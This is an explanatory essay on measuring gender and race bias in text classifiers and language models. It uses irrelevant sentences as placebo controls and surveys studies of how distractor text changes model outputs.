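# Irrelevant sentences as a control in bias measurement: whether they fool effect estimators, and how to test for it

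## What a bias effect is, and why an irrelevant sentence can test it

A text model takes a text and returns an output, such as a sentiment score or a diagnosis. Researchers who want to know whether a model treats people differently by gender or race often change only that property in the text and measure how much the output changes. The size of that change is the bias effect. The method is easy to run and explain, but models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with gender or race, and a careless measurement can count that response as bias.

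One way to check is to insert an irrelevant sentence, meaning one that carries no information about the person's gender or race, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." If the measurement then reports a gender effect that comes only from the sentence, the effect is spurious. Such sentences mislead some measuring procedures but not others, and researchers can identify the conditions that make the difference and test for them. Whether the model reacts to the sentence is a separate question from whether the procedure wrongly attributes that reaction to gender or race.

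### One pair of sentences

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains 8,640 short English sentences generated from eleven templates. Seven templates have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word. The other four have only the person slot ("I saw … in the market"). The person slot can be filled by one of forty first names common among African American or European American women and men, or by one of twenty noun phrases in matched pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". One resulting pair of sentences is "This woman made me feel angry" and "This man made me feel angry".

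Here the attribute, the property whose influence someone wants to measure, is gender. The two sentences form a counterfactual pair, which means they should be identical except for the value of the attribute. The second sentence shows what the first would have been if it were about a man. The model outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how angry the writer is. The corpus has no correct scores for its sentences, but they aren't needed because the test only checks whether both sentences in a pair get the same score.

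An effect estimator turns such outputs into one number for how much the attribute changes them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a very simple one, subtracting the male score from the female score and averaging over 1,584 comparisons per system. First names don't form natural pairs (Latoya has no obvious male counterpart), so for names they compared the average over all the female names with the average over all the male ones. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the mean difference was further from zero than chance would explain.

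They ran this test on 219 entries from fifty teams in a 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the entries consistently scored one gender higher, usually by 0.03 or less. Those systems are long obsolete, but their results show why an average difference near zero doesn't mean that a system ignores gender. Of the 46 entries that predicted anger, twelve showed no significant gender difference. The average gap was 0.042 where these twelve scored the female sentence higher and 0.043 where they scored it lower. For the 21 entries that scored female sentences significantly higher overall, the same figures were 0.019 and 0.014. Changing the gender word therefore changed the apparently unbiased systems' scores more than twice as much, but in both directions, so the changes cancelled out.

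A signed effect keeps the direction of each change, so it comes out near zero for those twelve systems. An unsigned effect counts only the size of each change and would come out large. Either is fine to use, but they measure different things, so a placebo check on one provides little information about the other.

The pair design has since become one of the two main ways to build a fairness benchmark. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides these benchmarks into counterfactual datasets, which use such pairs, and prompt-based datasets, which test what a model writes when given an opening or a question.

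### The average effect

Let Y stand for the model's output and T for the attribute, with T = 1 for a woman and T = 0 for a man. The average effect of the attribute is

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where E is an average over texts and "do" means that someone sets the attribute from outside and leaves everything else alone. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, start from this standard definition and adapt it to text classifiers. Without the "do", the formula gives the difference between texts that happen to be about women and texts that happen to be about men, which can be a very different number.

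*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Suppose an online forum puts a male icon on every post by default, only experienced users change it, and their posts get more likes. Posts with a female icon will then get more likes even if readers ignore the icons. Experience is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If the forum assigned icons by coin flip, the link between experience and icon would disappear, and the plain difference in likes would estimate the icon's effect.

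The forum can never observe how the same post would have done with the other icon. Someone who studies a text model is luckier, since the model will score both versions of a text. Given good counterfactual pairs, the average effect is simply the mean of the differences within pairs:

(1/N) × Σ [f(text i about a woman) − f(text i about a man)]

where f is the model and N the number of pairs. An effect computed this way from true pairs can serve as the reference effect, the value against which to check any other estimator. Some papers use an unsigned version. The reference effect in *CausaLM* adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities that the classifier gives to each class, so a move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) counts as 0.6.

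Pairs are hard to write outside templates, so researchers have also built estimators that work without them. Feder, Oved and colleagues give the example of a news commentary about a politician. If it were about a different politician, the topics, the adjectives and the other people mentioned would plausibly have been different too. The crudest estimator compares average outputs on texts with and without the attribute. *CausaLM* instead trains a second copy of the language model to "forget" the attribute and compares predictions based on each copy. All such procedures have to separate the attribute from the rest of the text indirectly, so they could wrongly count an irrelevant sentence's influence as part of the attribute's effect.

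### Repeating the measurement where the answer must be zero

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text changes incidental features of its wording along with the attribute, so even a perfect pair differs in more than gender. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They could not distinguish the two rates statistically, so the gender-swap result alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

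The gender figure needed a second measurement in a case where the right answer was already known. Epidemiologists have thought about this problem for longer than anyone in language processing, because they often cannot randomise who gets exposed to what. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology. The idea came from the laboratory, where an experimenter reruns a procedure without the key ingredient, and any effect that still appears must have come from something else.

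*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives an example from earlier work on air pollution and mortality. An analyst who has found that deaths rise with pollution can repeat the analysis using the pollution level from the day after the deaths, which cannot have caused them. If the analysis still finds an effect, something else, such as the season, is probably driving both pollution and deaths, and it may also explain part of the original finding.

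Lipsitch and colleagues, as summarised by Bots and colleagues, set two conditions for a valid negative control. The control must have no causal link to the outcome, and it must share the sources of bias that threaten the original comparison. Researchers tend to neglect the second condition. In a review of 184 papers with negative controls, cited by Bots and colleagues, only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the variable of interest.

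Political scientists and economists more often say "placebo test" than "negative control", and Hunter and colleagues note that researchers use both terms for different checks. Here a placebo test means running the whole measurement on a change that should have no effect, to see whether the measurement still shows one. Its complement is a positive control, a change with a known large effect. Hunter and colleagues give the example of biologists who screen compounds for the ability to stop bacterial growth and include an antibiotic that is certain to stop it. Bias measurement needs a positive control too, because an estimator that always returns zero would pass every placebo test.

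For a text model, an irrelevant sentence is a natural candidate for the placebo. It must carry no information about the attribute, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds. By analogy with the second condition, it should also disturb the measurement as a real attribute change or a real text would, by adding words and shifting the position of others, and it should go through the same model and estimator. An extra blank space at the end of the text carries no information about gender either, but it changes the text so little that it is a weak test of the measurement.

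The analogy with epidemiology is imperfect. Tomorrow's pollution has no effect on today's deaths, but an irrelevant sentence may well change the model's output, because it is part of the input. Only the part of that change that the estimator attributes to gender must be zero. Calling both the whole change and this part "the effect of the sentence" causes much confusion.

### Three claims that go by the name "zero effect"

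A report that an irrelevant sentence had "zero effect" could mean any of the following:

1. Inserting the sentence does not move the model's output. This is a claim about the model alone.
2. Inserting the sentence does not change the estimated effect of the attribute. This depends on the model and the estimator together.
3. The estimator returns zero when the attribute truly has no effect, even with irrelevant sentences in the data. This is a claim about the estimator.

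A small invented case shows how far they can come apart. Suppose a model computes its anger score as

score = 0.60 + b × T − 0.08 × S

where T is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, S is 1 if the text also contains "The shop on the corner opens at nine" and 0 if it does not, and b is the model's true gender effect. The estimator is the subtraction within pairs, with the shop sentence in both texts of a pair or in neither.

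| True gender effect b | Shop sentence | Score, woman | Score, man | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | absent | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | present | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0 | absent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | present | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

The irrelevant sentence lowers every score by 0.08, but the estimated gender effect stays at 0.03, and the estimator correctly returns zero for the model that ignores gender. An auditor would be wrong to dismiss the gender effect of 0.03 as noise just because the drop of 0.08 is larger. Comparing the two sizes, as Yang and colleagues do with their paraphrases and a fixed irrelevant sentence, tests whether the model is more sensitive to gender than to edits in general. That is often worth knowing, but a model can have a small, consistent gender effect even if it reacts more strongly to a remark about a shop.

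The subtraction works here because the shop sentence is in both texts of each pair, so its effect cancels. If an estimator compares separate groups of texts instead, the effect may not cancel, for instance when the sentence appears more often in texts about women than in texts about men.

An irrelevant sentence can change the model's actual bias effect, so a change in the estimate may be correct. Suppose that with the shop sentence present the scores were 0.53 for the woman and 0.52 for the man. The gap has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01, and an estimate of 0.01 is right, because the model gives gender less weight in the longer text. Real systems may behave a little like this. Among the sentiment-task entries that Kiritchenko and Mohammad studied, those that scored the female sentence higher had an average gap of 0.025 on sentences without emotion words, against 0.020 on the whole corpus. They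 concluded that gender words can matter more in neutral surroundings. To tell a real change from an estimator error, the auditor has to recompute the reference effect on pairs that contain the irrelevant sentence and check whether the estimate changed with it.

The clearest test of an estimator is whether it returns zero when it should, but this requires a model known to ignore the attribute, and such models are hard to find. Balanced training data do not guarantee one. Feder, Oved and colleagues trained a classifier on an enlarged version of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, with irrelevant sentences added, in which gender had almost no correlation with the emotion labels. The reference effect of gender was still 0.086 on their unsigned scale, so an estimator that reported a gender effect for this classifier would have been correct. They suspected that the gender information came from BERT,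 the pretrained language model underneath the classifier.

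## How an irrelevant sentence can produce a false bias estimate

An estimator can wrongly count a model's response to an irrelevant sentence, or to other incidental wording, as a gender effect. This can happen when the sentence is more common in texts about women, or when it is tied to gender through the label that a classifier learns to predict. It can also happen when the estimator ignores the direction of each change, or when the edit that changes gender also changes something else. The numbers in the derivations are illustrative. Most of the derivations assume a model with no gender bias, so any nonzero estimate in them is an error.

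### Uneven placement

Suppose a sentiment model adds g to its score whenever a text contains "The shop on the corner opens at nine", and gender has no influence on the score. The sentence appears in a share p1 of the texts about women and a share p0 of the texts about men. It therefore raises the women's average by g × p1 and the men's by g × p0. A plain group comparison, which subtracts one average from the other, reports

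g × p1 − g × p0 = g(p1 − p0)

With g = 0.10, p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.1, that comes to 0.04:

| Group | Texts with the sentence | Texts without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 texts about women | 50, scoring 0.60 | 50, scoring 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100 texts about men | 10, scoring 0.60 | 90, scoring 0.50 | 0.51 |

Collecting more texts doesn't help, because with a million texts in the same proportions the gap would still be 0.04, and the p-value from a significance test would be even smaller. The error can also hide a real bias. If the model scored texts about women 0.04 lower because of their gender, the two effects would cancel and the audit would find no gap.

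An auditor who controls the texts can remove the problem by putting the sentence in both members of each counterfactual pair or in neither. If there are no pairs, the auditor can put it in the same share of each group's texts. Assigning the sentence by coin flip also works on average, but it leaves some imbalance in any one sample. With 100 texts per group and a fair coin, the shares typically differ by about 0.07, which shifts the bias estimate up or down by about 0.007 when g = 0.10. With 10,000 texts per group, the typical error is a tenth of that.

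With texts that other people wrote, the auditor has to adjust afterwards. The standard tool is the backdoor adjustment, which Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, write as

ATE = E_C [ E(Y | T = 1, C) − E(Y | T = 0, C) ]

Here the confounder C is whether the text contains the shop sentence. The analyst compares women with men among the texts that have the sentence, does the same among those that lack it, and averages the two differences, weighting each by how common that kind of text is. In the table both differences are zero, so the false effect disappears.

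But the analyst has to know what belongs in C, which in ordinary prose could be almost anything in the text. Pryzant and colleagues prove that an estimate can be arbitrarily far off if the analyst doesn't adjust for the rest of the text. They also consider the common case where a classifier has to guess whether a text has the attribute. Wrong guesses then only shrink the estimate towards zero, provided that the analyst adjusts for the rest of the text, the classifier beats chance, and the effect has the same sign in all texts.

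Whether the 0.04 is an error depends on which effect is being estimated. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) distinguishes the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the influence of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. For the isolated effect, the rest of the text must have the same distribution in both groups. If texts about women really do mention the shop more often, they do get higher scores, and the model's users may care about that. But the higher scores are not evidence that the model responds to gender, which is the usual claim in a bias audit.

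One way to give both groups the same distribution is to weight each text by one over the probability of its attribute value given the rest of the text. In the table, 10 of the 60 texts with the sentence are about men, so each gets a weight of 6, and each of the 50 about women gets a weight of 1.2. After weighting, the sentence appears in 30% of each group, and the gap disappears.

If only one man's text had contained the sentence, that text would have carried a weight of 51, and the estimate would have depended heavily on it. If no man's text had contained it, no weighting could have separated the sentence from gender without further assumptions. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. A richer description of the surrounding text leaves out less that matters, but it also picks out more kinds of text that occur almost only with one value of the attribute. An auditor who can place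 the sentences evenly avoids this trade-off for those sentences.

### A link through the label

A sentence can be more common in texts about one gender even if nobody considered gender when placing it. Texts for training and testing a classifier have labels, such as "anger" or "joy". If a sentence is more common in angry texts, and angry texts are more often about women, the sentence will be more common in texts about women.

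In the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus, Feder and colleagues used thirteen irrelevant sentences and made three of them five times as likely as each of the others under a given label. If each of the other ten has probability w, then 10w + 3 × 5w = 25w = 1. So w is 0.04, and each favoured sentence has probability 0.20.

Now suppose there are only two labels, anger and joy, equally common and with different favoured sentences, and that 90% of the anger texts and 10% of the joy texts are about women. One of anger's three favoured sentences appears in 0.60 of the anger texts and, at the ordinary rate, in 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 of the joy texts. The shares by gender are

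women: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.552

men: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.168

If each of these sentences raises the anger score by 0.10, they add about 0.038 to the gap between women and men. The whole gap would be much larger, since most of the women's texts really are angry. If each of joy's favoured sentences also lowers the anger score by 0.10, they add another 0.038. A classifier trained on such data could plausibly react this way, because the sentences help predict the label.

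The difference between the two shares factors neatly:

0.552 − 0.168 = (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.60 − 0.12) = 0.384

The false effect is the product of two factors, the link between gender and label and the link between sentence and label, so it is zero if either link is zero. The auditor can therefore remove it by making each gender equally common under every label, or by drawing the irrelevant sentences with the same probabilities whatever the label is. For a dataset that already exists, the auditor can compare women with men within each label. This removes the false effect because among the anger texts, 60% of both groups contain a favoured sentence. Weakening one link reduces the false effect in proportion, so a split of 55% to 45% instead of 90% to 10% would reduce it to about 0.005.

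This is a problem for estimators that remove gender from a model's internal representation of a text. In the example, 77% of the texts with one of the sentences favoured for anger are about women (0.552 out of 0.552 + 0.168), so the sentence predicts gender fairly well even though it doesn't mention it. A procedure that deletes whatever helps to predict gender may also delete traces of the sentence and count the resulting change in output as an effect of gender.

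Feder and colleagues report that an earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues tends to overestimate effects because it does not protect correlated concepts. That method repeatedly trains linear classifiers to detect an attribute and removes the information they rely on. *CausaLM* adds a training task that preserves a chosen correlated concept while the attribute is removed. This protects only the concepts the researcher thought of, so I expect breaking the correlation in the data to be safer where possible.

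### Averages that ignore direction

Even perfectly balanced placement doesn't protect an unsigned effect. Suppose an edit with no systematic influence raises the score of some texts and lowers that of others, and the changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average change is zero. The average size of the change is

E|D| = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 s

which is zero only if no score moves at all. With s = 0.05, an unsigned estimator reports an effect of 0.040. Over 1,000 texts, the signed average would typically land within about 0.002 of zero. A bigger sample brings the signed average closer to zero, while the unsigned one settles ever more firmly on 0.040.

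The same thing happens when the output is a choice between answers and the auditor counts how often the answer changes. If a model samples its answers and picks "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time for a certain text, two independent runs on the same text will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An auditor who swapped the patient's gender between the runs and compared the result with zero would report an 18% gender effect, even if gender had no effect on the model's answers.

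Subtracting the noise doesn't correct the estimate either. Suppose gender adds 0.03 to every score, on top of random changes with s = 0.05. The average size of the change rises only from 0.040 to 0.047, so subtracting 0.040 leaves 0.007, less than a quarter of the true effect.

Keeping the sign until after averaging removes the false effect. The formal definition of the effect in *CausaLM* averages the class probabilities over texts before adding up the absolute differences, so opposite changes in different texts can cancel. Taking absolute values for each text before averaging prevents this cancellation. An auditor who wants the unsigned number, to catch opposite biases that would otherwise cancel, should compare it with the noise floor, measured with an irrelevant change, instead of with zero.

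### Edits that change more than the attribute

An auditor might test for gender bias by appending "The patient is a woman" to a text and comparing the model's scores with and without that sentence. If any extra sentence raises the score by 0.05, the auditor will report a gender effect of 0.05, even though a sentence about the weather would have raised the score by the same amount. Appending "The patient is a man" to the original text removes this error, because both versions then have an extra sentence of the same form.

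Replacing "Dan" with "Sara" is cleaner, but the two names also differ in how common they are and in their other associations. Yang and colleagues connect this to treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption in causal inference that every way of delivering a treatment has the same outcome.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, explain the assumption with surgery. If three surgeons perform the same operation and differ in skill, "surgery" is one treatment with three versions. Let Y_j(a, k) be the outcome for patient j under version k of treatment a. Treatment variation irrelevance says that

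Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′)

for every patient and every two versions k and k′ of the same treatment. If the surgeons' results differ, this is false, and "the effect of surgery on this patient" has no single value. In a text, "make this person a woman" has many versions too. The auditor can change the name, the pronouns or the word "male", and a model may respond differently to each.

Suppose gender has no effect on a model's score, but each first name shifts the score by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across names. An audit that uses one male and one female name will typically find a difference of around 0.03 × √2 = 0.042. Running the same two names through 10,000 sentences won't reduce this error, but using twenty names for each gender reduces it to about 0.009. This only works if the names' other effects on the score are unrelated to gender. If the female names in the list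 are all rarer than the male ones, the average difference will still include any effect of rarity.

VanderWeele and Hernan show that, with the right adjustments, an estimate that averages over versions of a treatment compares outcomes if everyone received the treatment with outcomes if everyone received the control. In both cases, each person gets the version they would have received in that study. A finding that a model scores women lower therefore applies to the mix of wordings in the audit. The model could still score women higher under some of those wordings.

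The required adjustments include common causes of treatment and version, which are easy to overlook. A patient's health plan may influence both whether they have surgery and which surgeon operates. Ignoring the plan biases the comparison even if it affects recovery only through those two choices. In a collection of news texts, genre could play the same role if obituaries and sports reports differ both in how often they feature women and in how they refer to women. Randomising the treatment removes these common causes, but it doesn't make the versions equivalent. For text, randomising means assigning gender at random to otherwise comparable texts.

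Race may be a real case of a biased version. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial adjectives into template sentences and asked models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify the sentiment. On one set of templates, most of the fine-tuned models mistook positive or neutral sentences about White people for negative ones more often than the average across racial groups. The researchers doubt that this reflects a real bias against White people. American writers often mention race when a person isn't White and leave it out when the person is, so "White president" sounds stranger than "Black president". Swapping the adjective would then change both the race and how odd the wording is.

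This explanation is a hypothesis, which they say needs further investigation. If it is right, averaging over templates can't fix the problem, because every template that states the race explicitly has it. The auditor would need to try other ways of indicating race, such as names, and check whether the effect remains.

There is some dispute about the theory. Judea Pearl, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, argues that the consistency rule, which links hypothetical outcomes to observed ones, is a theorem that needs no change even when versions of a treatment have side effects. The dispute seems to matter little for someone auditing a text model, because the strangeness of "White president" can move the score whether it counts as a second version or as a side effect.

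Yang and colleagues list three established ways to handle multiple versions of an intervention: define the intervention more narrowly, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over versions is still meaningful. Their comparison with paraphrases is a form of the third. The narrow definition is the easiest to defend, but people seldom want to know "the effect of replacing Dan with Sara".

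### When the attribute's effect really changes

A changed estimate can also be correct, as when the shop sentence shrank the true gap from 0.03 to 0.01. The true gap can change even if the sentence and gender don't interact inside the model. Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, and then convert it to a probability. The same difference in log-odds produces a larger difference in probability near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

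Suppose gender always adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and an irrelevant sentence moves the baseline, meaning the log-odds for the text about a man:

| Baseline log-odds | Probability, man | Probability, woman | Gender effect in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.924 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.007 |

If the sentence moves the baseline from 0 to 2, the effect in probability falls from 0.122 to 0.043. Both numbers are correct, but an auditor might mistake the drop for an estimation error caused by the sentence. If half of the pairs contained the sentence, the average effect would be 0.083, which would also be correct for that set of texts.

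Measured in log-odds, the effect is 0.5 in every row. Both scales are worth reporting, because the probability matters to the person the decision affects. In real models, the log-odds effect may not stay constant, and if it also shrinks, that would suggest the sentence has changed how much weight the model gives to gender.

Yang and colleagues found a real effect of about this size when they asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If the log-odds started near zero, that would lower the probability of "professor" by about 12 percentage points. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so most biographies were far from the point where the answer changes. The gender swap therefore changed under one percentage point more answers than a paraphrase did.

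A moving baseline may also explain some of the instability in bias benchmarks. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) studied WinoGender, which tests how a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. In one example, an engineer informs a client "that he would need to make all future payments on time". The bias score is the percentage of sentences in which the model's choice changes when "he" is swapped with "she", so it is unsigned. The researchers added clauses that are irrelevant to the answer, such as "who just returned from the beach".

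The scores changed considerably, and the same addition could raise one model's score and lower another's. A system built on SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when a clause was added after the second person mentioned. Selvam and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks don't measure social bias reliably. They point out that a model might tend to link "she" to the nearest noun, which the score would count as a gender stereotype about occupations.

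That is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show that each score was wrong for its own sentences. A clause after "client" puts more words between the client and the pronoun, which could move a model closer to or further from the point where it switches its answer. The same influence of gender would then change more or fewer answers. Counting changed answers can't distinguish this from a change in gender's influence, but measuring the log-odds for the two candidates could.

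### The dilution effect in people

People's judgements also change when they learn irrelevant facts. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, after experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981). *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes how participants predicted a student's grade average from the number of hours the student studied each week, either 3 or 31. They made strong predictions from this fact alone, but more moderate ones when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

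Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with facts that at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated as having no value for predicting grades. Further groups confirmed that the facts were also useless in combination and didn't suggest an average student. Participants who saw only the study hours predicted grades that were on average 0.575 points from the stated average of 3.0. Among those who also saw the irrelevant facts, the distance was 0.315. The predicted gap between the hard-working and the idle student therefore fell from about 1.15 grade points to 0.63.

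Here the high prediction came down and the low one went up, so the study hours themselves had less influence. A baseline shift like the one in the table would have pushed both predictions in the same direction. If an auditor treated these participants as a model and measured the effect of study hours, the smaller estimate would be correct for descriptions that include irrelevant facts.

The effect was stronger in participants who expected to justify their judgements in an interview. Their predictions went from 0.62 grade points away from the average to 0.11. Their written thoughts suggest this was because some of them treated facts that the raters considered irrelevant as informative. One took the fact that the student had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades. Another inferred from occasional sport that the student had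 a lot of energy.

Psychologists disagree about the cause of the dilution effect. Nisbett and colleagues thought that people judge how closely a person resembles the typical high or low achiever, and that extra details reduce the resemblance. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the conversational rule that people usually mention things because they matter. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence wrongly at all, using an experiment in which participants judged how much more likely the evidence was under one hypothesis than another.

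Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, report that the effect depends on which irrelevant facts the experimenter picks. Details that make the person seem less typical of the category weaken the prediction, and more typical details can remove the weakening or even reverse it. None of these experiments involved a language model, but they show that a sentence can pass a careful test of irrelevance on its own and still change how much the relevant information counts. An auditor who finds a smaller gender effect after adding such a sentence therefore shouldn't assume that the estimator is at fault.

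## How far language models react to irrelevant sentences

Irrelevant facts changed people's predictions in the dilution experiments, and irrelevant text changes the output of language models too. If an auditor adds an irrelevant sentence to a text and compares the model's outputs with and without it, the difference will be zero only if the model ignores the sentence. Most of the evidence on whether models do so comes from studies of how easily extra text turns a model's right answers into wrong ones, not from studies of bias.

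### Distractors in reading and arithmetic

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen systems on SQuAD, where a system answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph, which they wrote by changing key words in the question, making up an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. For a question asking which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". The sixteen systems' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

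Part of that fall came from selection, because the researchers tried up to five such sentences for each paragraph and kept the one that lowered the system's score most. When they picked one at random instead, the average score was about 47%. The random sentence lowered people's score only slightly, from 92.6% to 89.2%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests that includes a kind much closer to a placebo, the invariance test. The tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and counts how often the prediction changes anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues added random web links and user names to tweets about airlines and ran the tweets through five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial. Between 7.4% and 24.8% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. A change counted only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1, so these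 figures leave out smaller reactions.

Ribeiro and colleagues also replaced people's names in the tweets with other names. In four of the five classifiers, this changed fewer predictions than adding the random strings did. Someone who had tested only the names might have concluded that the classifiers were sensitive to names in particular. The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to reading-comprehension passages, and a BERT system trained on SQuAD failed this test 9.8% of the time.

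Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, inserted one irrelevant sentence into school arithmetic problems, just before the question. They used 100 fairly easy problems and tested each with about forty different sentences. OpenAI's Codex model, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved only 6% of the problems with every sentence tested.

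Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from twenty attempts raised it to 88.1%.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) included math problems with remarks that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and on the last day "five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by more than 65% on such problems. Accuracy also dropped significantly even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model and one of the stronger models tested.

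### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added irrelevant statements to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The statements either used a clinical word in a non-clinical sense or mentioned an unrelated health condition, and they reduced accuracy by up to 17.9%. Fine-tuning the models on medical text or giving them retrieved documents didn't remove the effect and sometimes reduced accuracy further.

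Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven benchmarks, including BBQ, which tests whether a model's answers follow social stereotypes. They added whole documents or conversations, so their results don't apply directly to single sentences. The table shows the models' accuracy on BBQ in percent with nothing added, with a random document, with a random chat between other people and a chatbot, and with a "hard negative", a misleading text that a language model generated from the question.

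| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 33.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 82.0 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0 | 52.6 | 54.7 | 61.0 |

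A random document lowered the scores of the five larger models by 2 to 8 points, and those of the two smallest by 28 and 20. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues say random distractors caused the drops to 60.5 and 33.7, but their results table lists both figures under hard negatives.

Gemini 2.5 Pro makes more errors on BBQ after an unrelated chat, so an auditor who treated BBQ accuracy as a bias score would rate it as more biased. That rating would be right if the chat made the model rely more on stereotypes, but the extra errors might have nothing to do with stereotypes. To find out, the auditor would have to count how many of the new errors match the stereotype.

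Some models stay accurate when given text that is completely unrelated to the question. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen models with downloadable weights a four-step chain of rules ("if X then Y") about items with meaningless names, and asked whether the last item followed from the first. They then mixed in up to 128 rules about other such items. Nine of the sixteen models never fell below 95% accuracy. The lowest accuracy was 65%, for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 extra rules, and three smaller models scored 80% with 128.

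Training a model to reason at length didn't reliably help. Four of the nine reasoning models fell below 95% at some point, as did three of the seven others. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy declined as models reasoned more. Similarly, Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant facts affected people more if they expected to justify their judgements, although the causes may be different.

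The good results in the logic test are weaker evidence than they look. Islam and colleagues used 20 prompts per setting, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%. The correct answer in this part of the test was also always "True", so a model that answered "True" to everything would have scored 100%. In another part, the rules contradicted each other and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". The models without special reasoning training almost always answered incorrectly there, usually with "True".

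The sentences in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) are the closest of these to a placebo. The researchers put a neutral sentence on the same general topic before each question. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" preceded a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. To check that such sentences were neutral, they tested 26 models on high-school statistics questions, collecting 30 answers to each question with a sentence and 30 without. The change in the number of correct answers was centred near zero for every model.

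Individual answers still changed. Wu and colleagues measured how far the whole distribution of answers moved and found that even the strongest models weren't fully stable. Newer models were generally more consistent than older ones on the statistics questions. The signed effect of a neutral sentence was therefore about zero, but the unsigned effect was larger. Some of the unsigned effect is probably sampling noise, since two sets of 30 answers to an identical prompt will usually differ a little.

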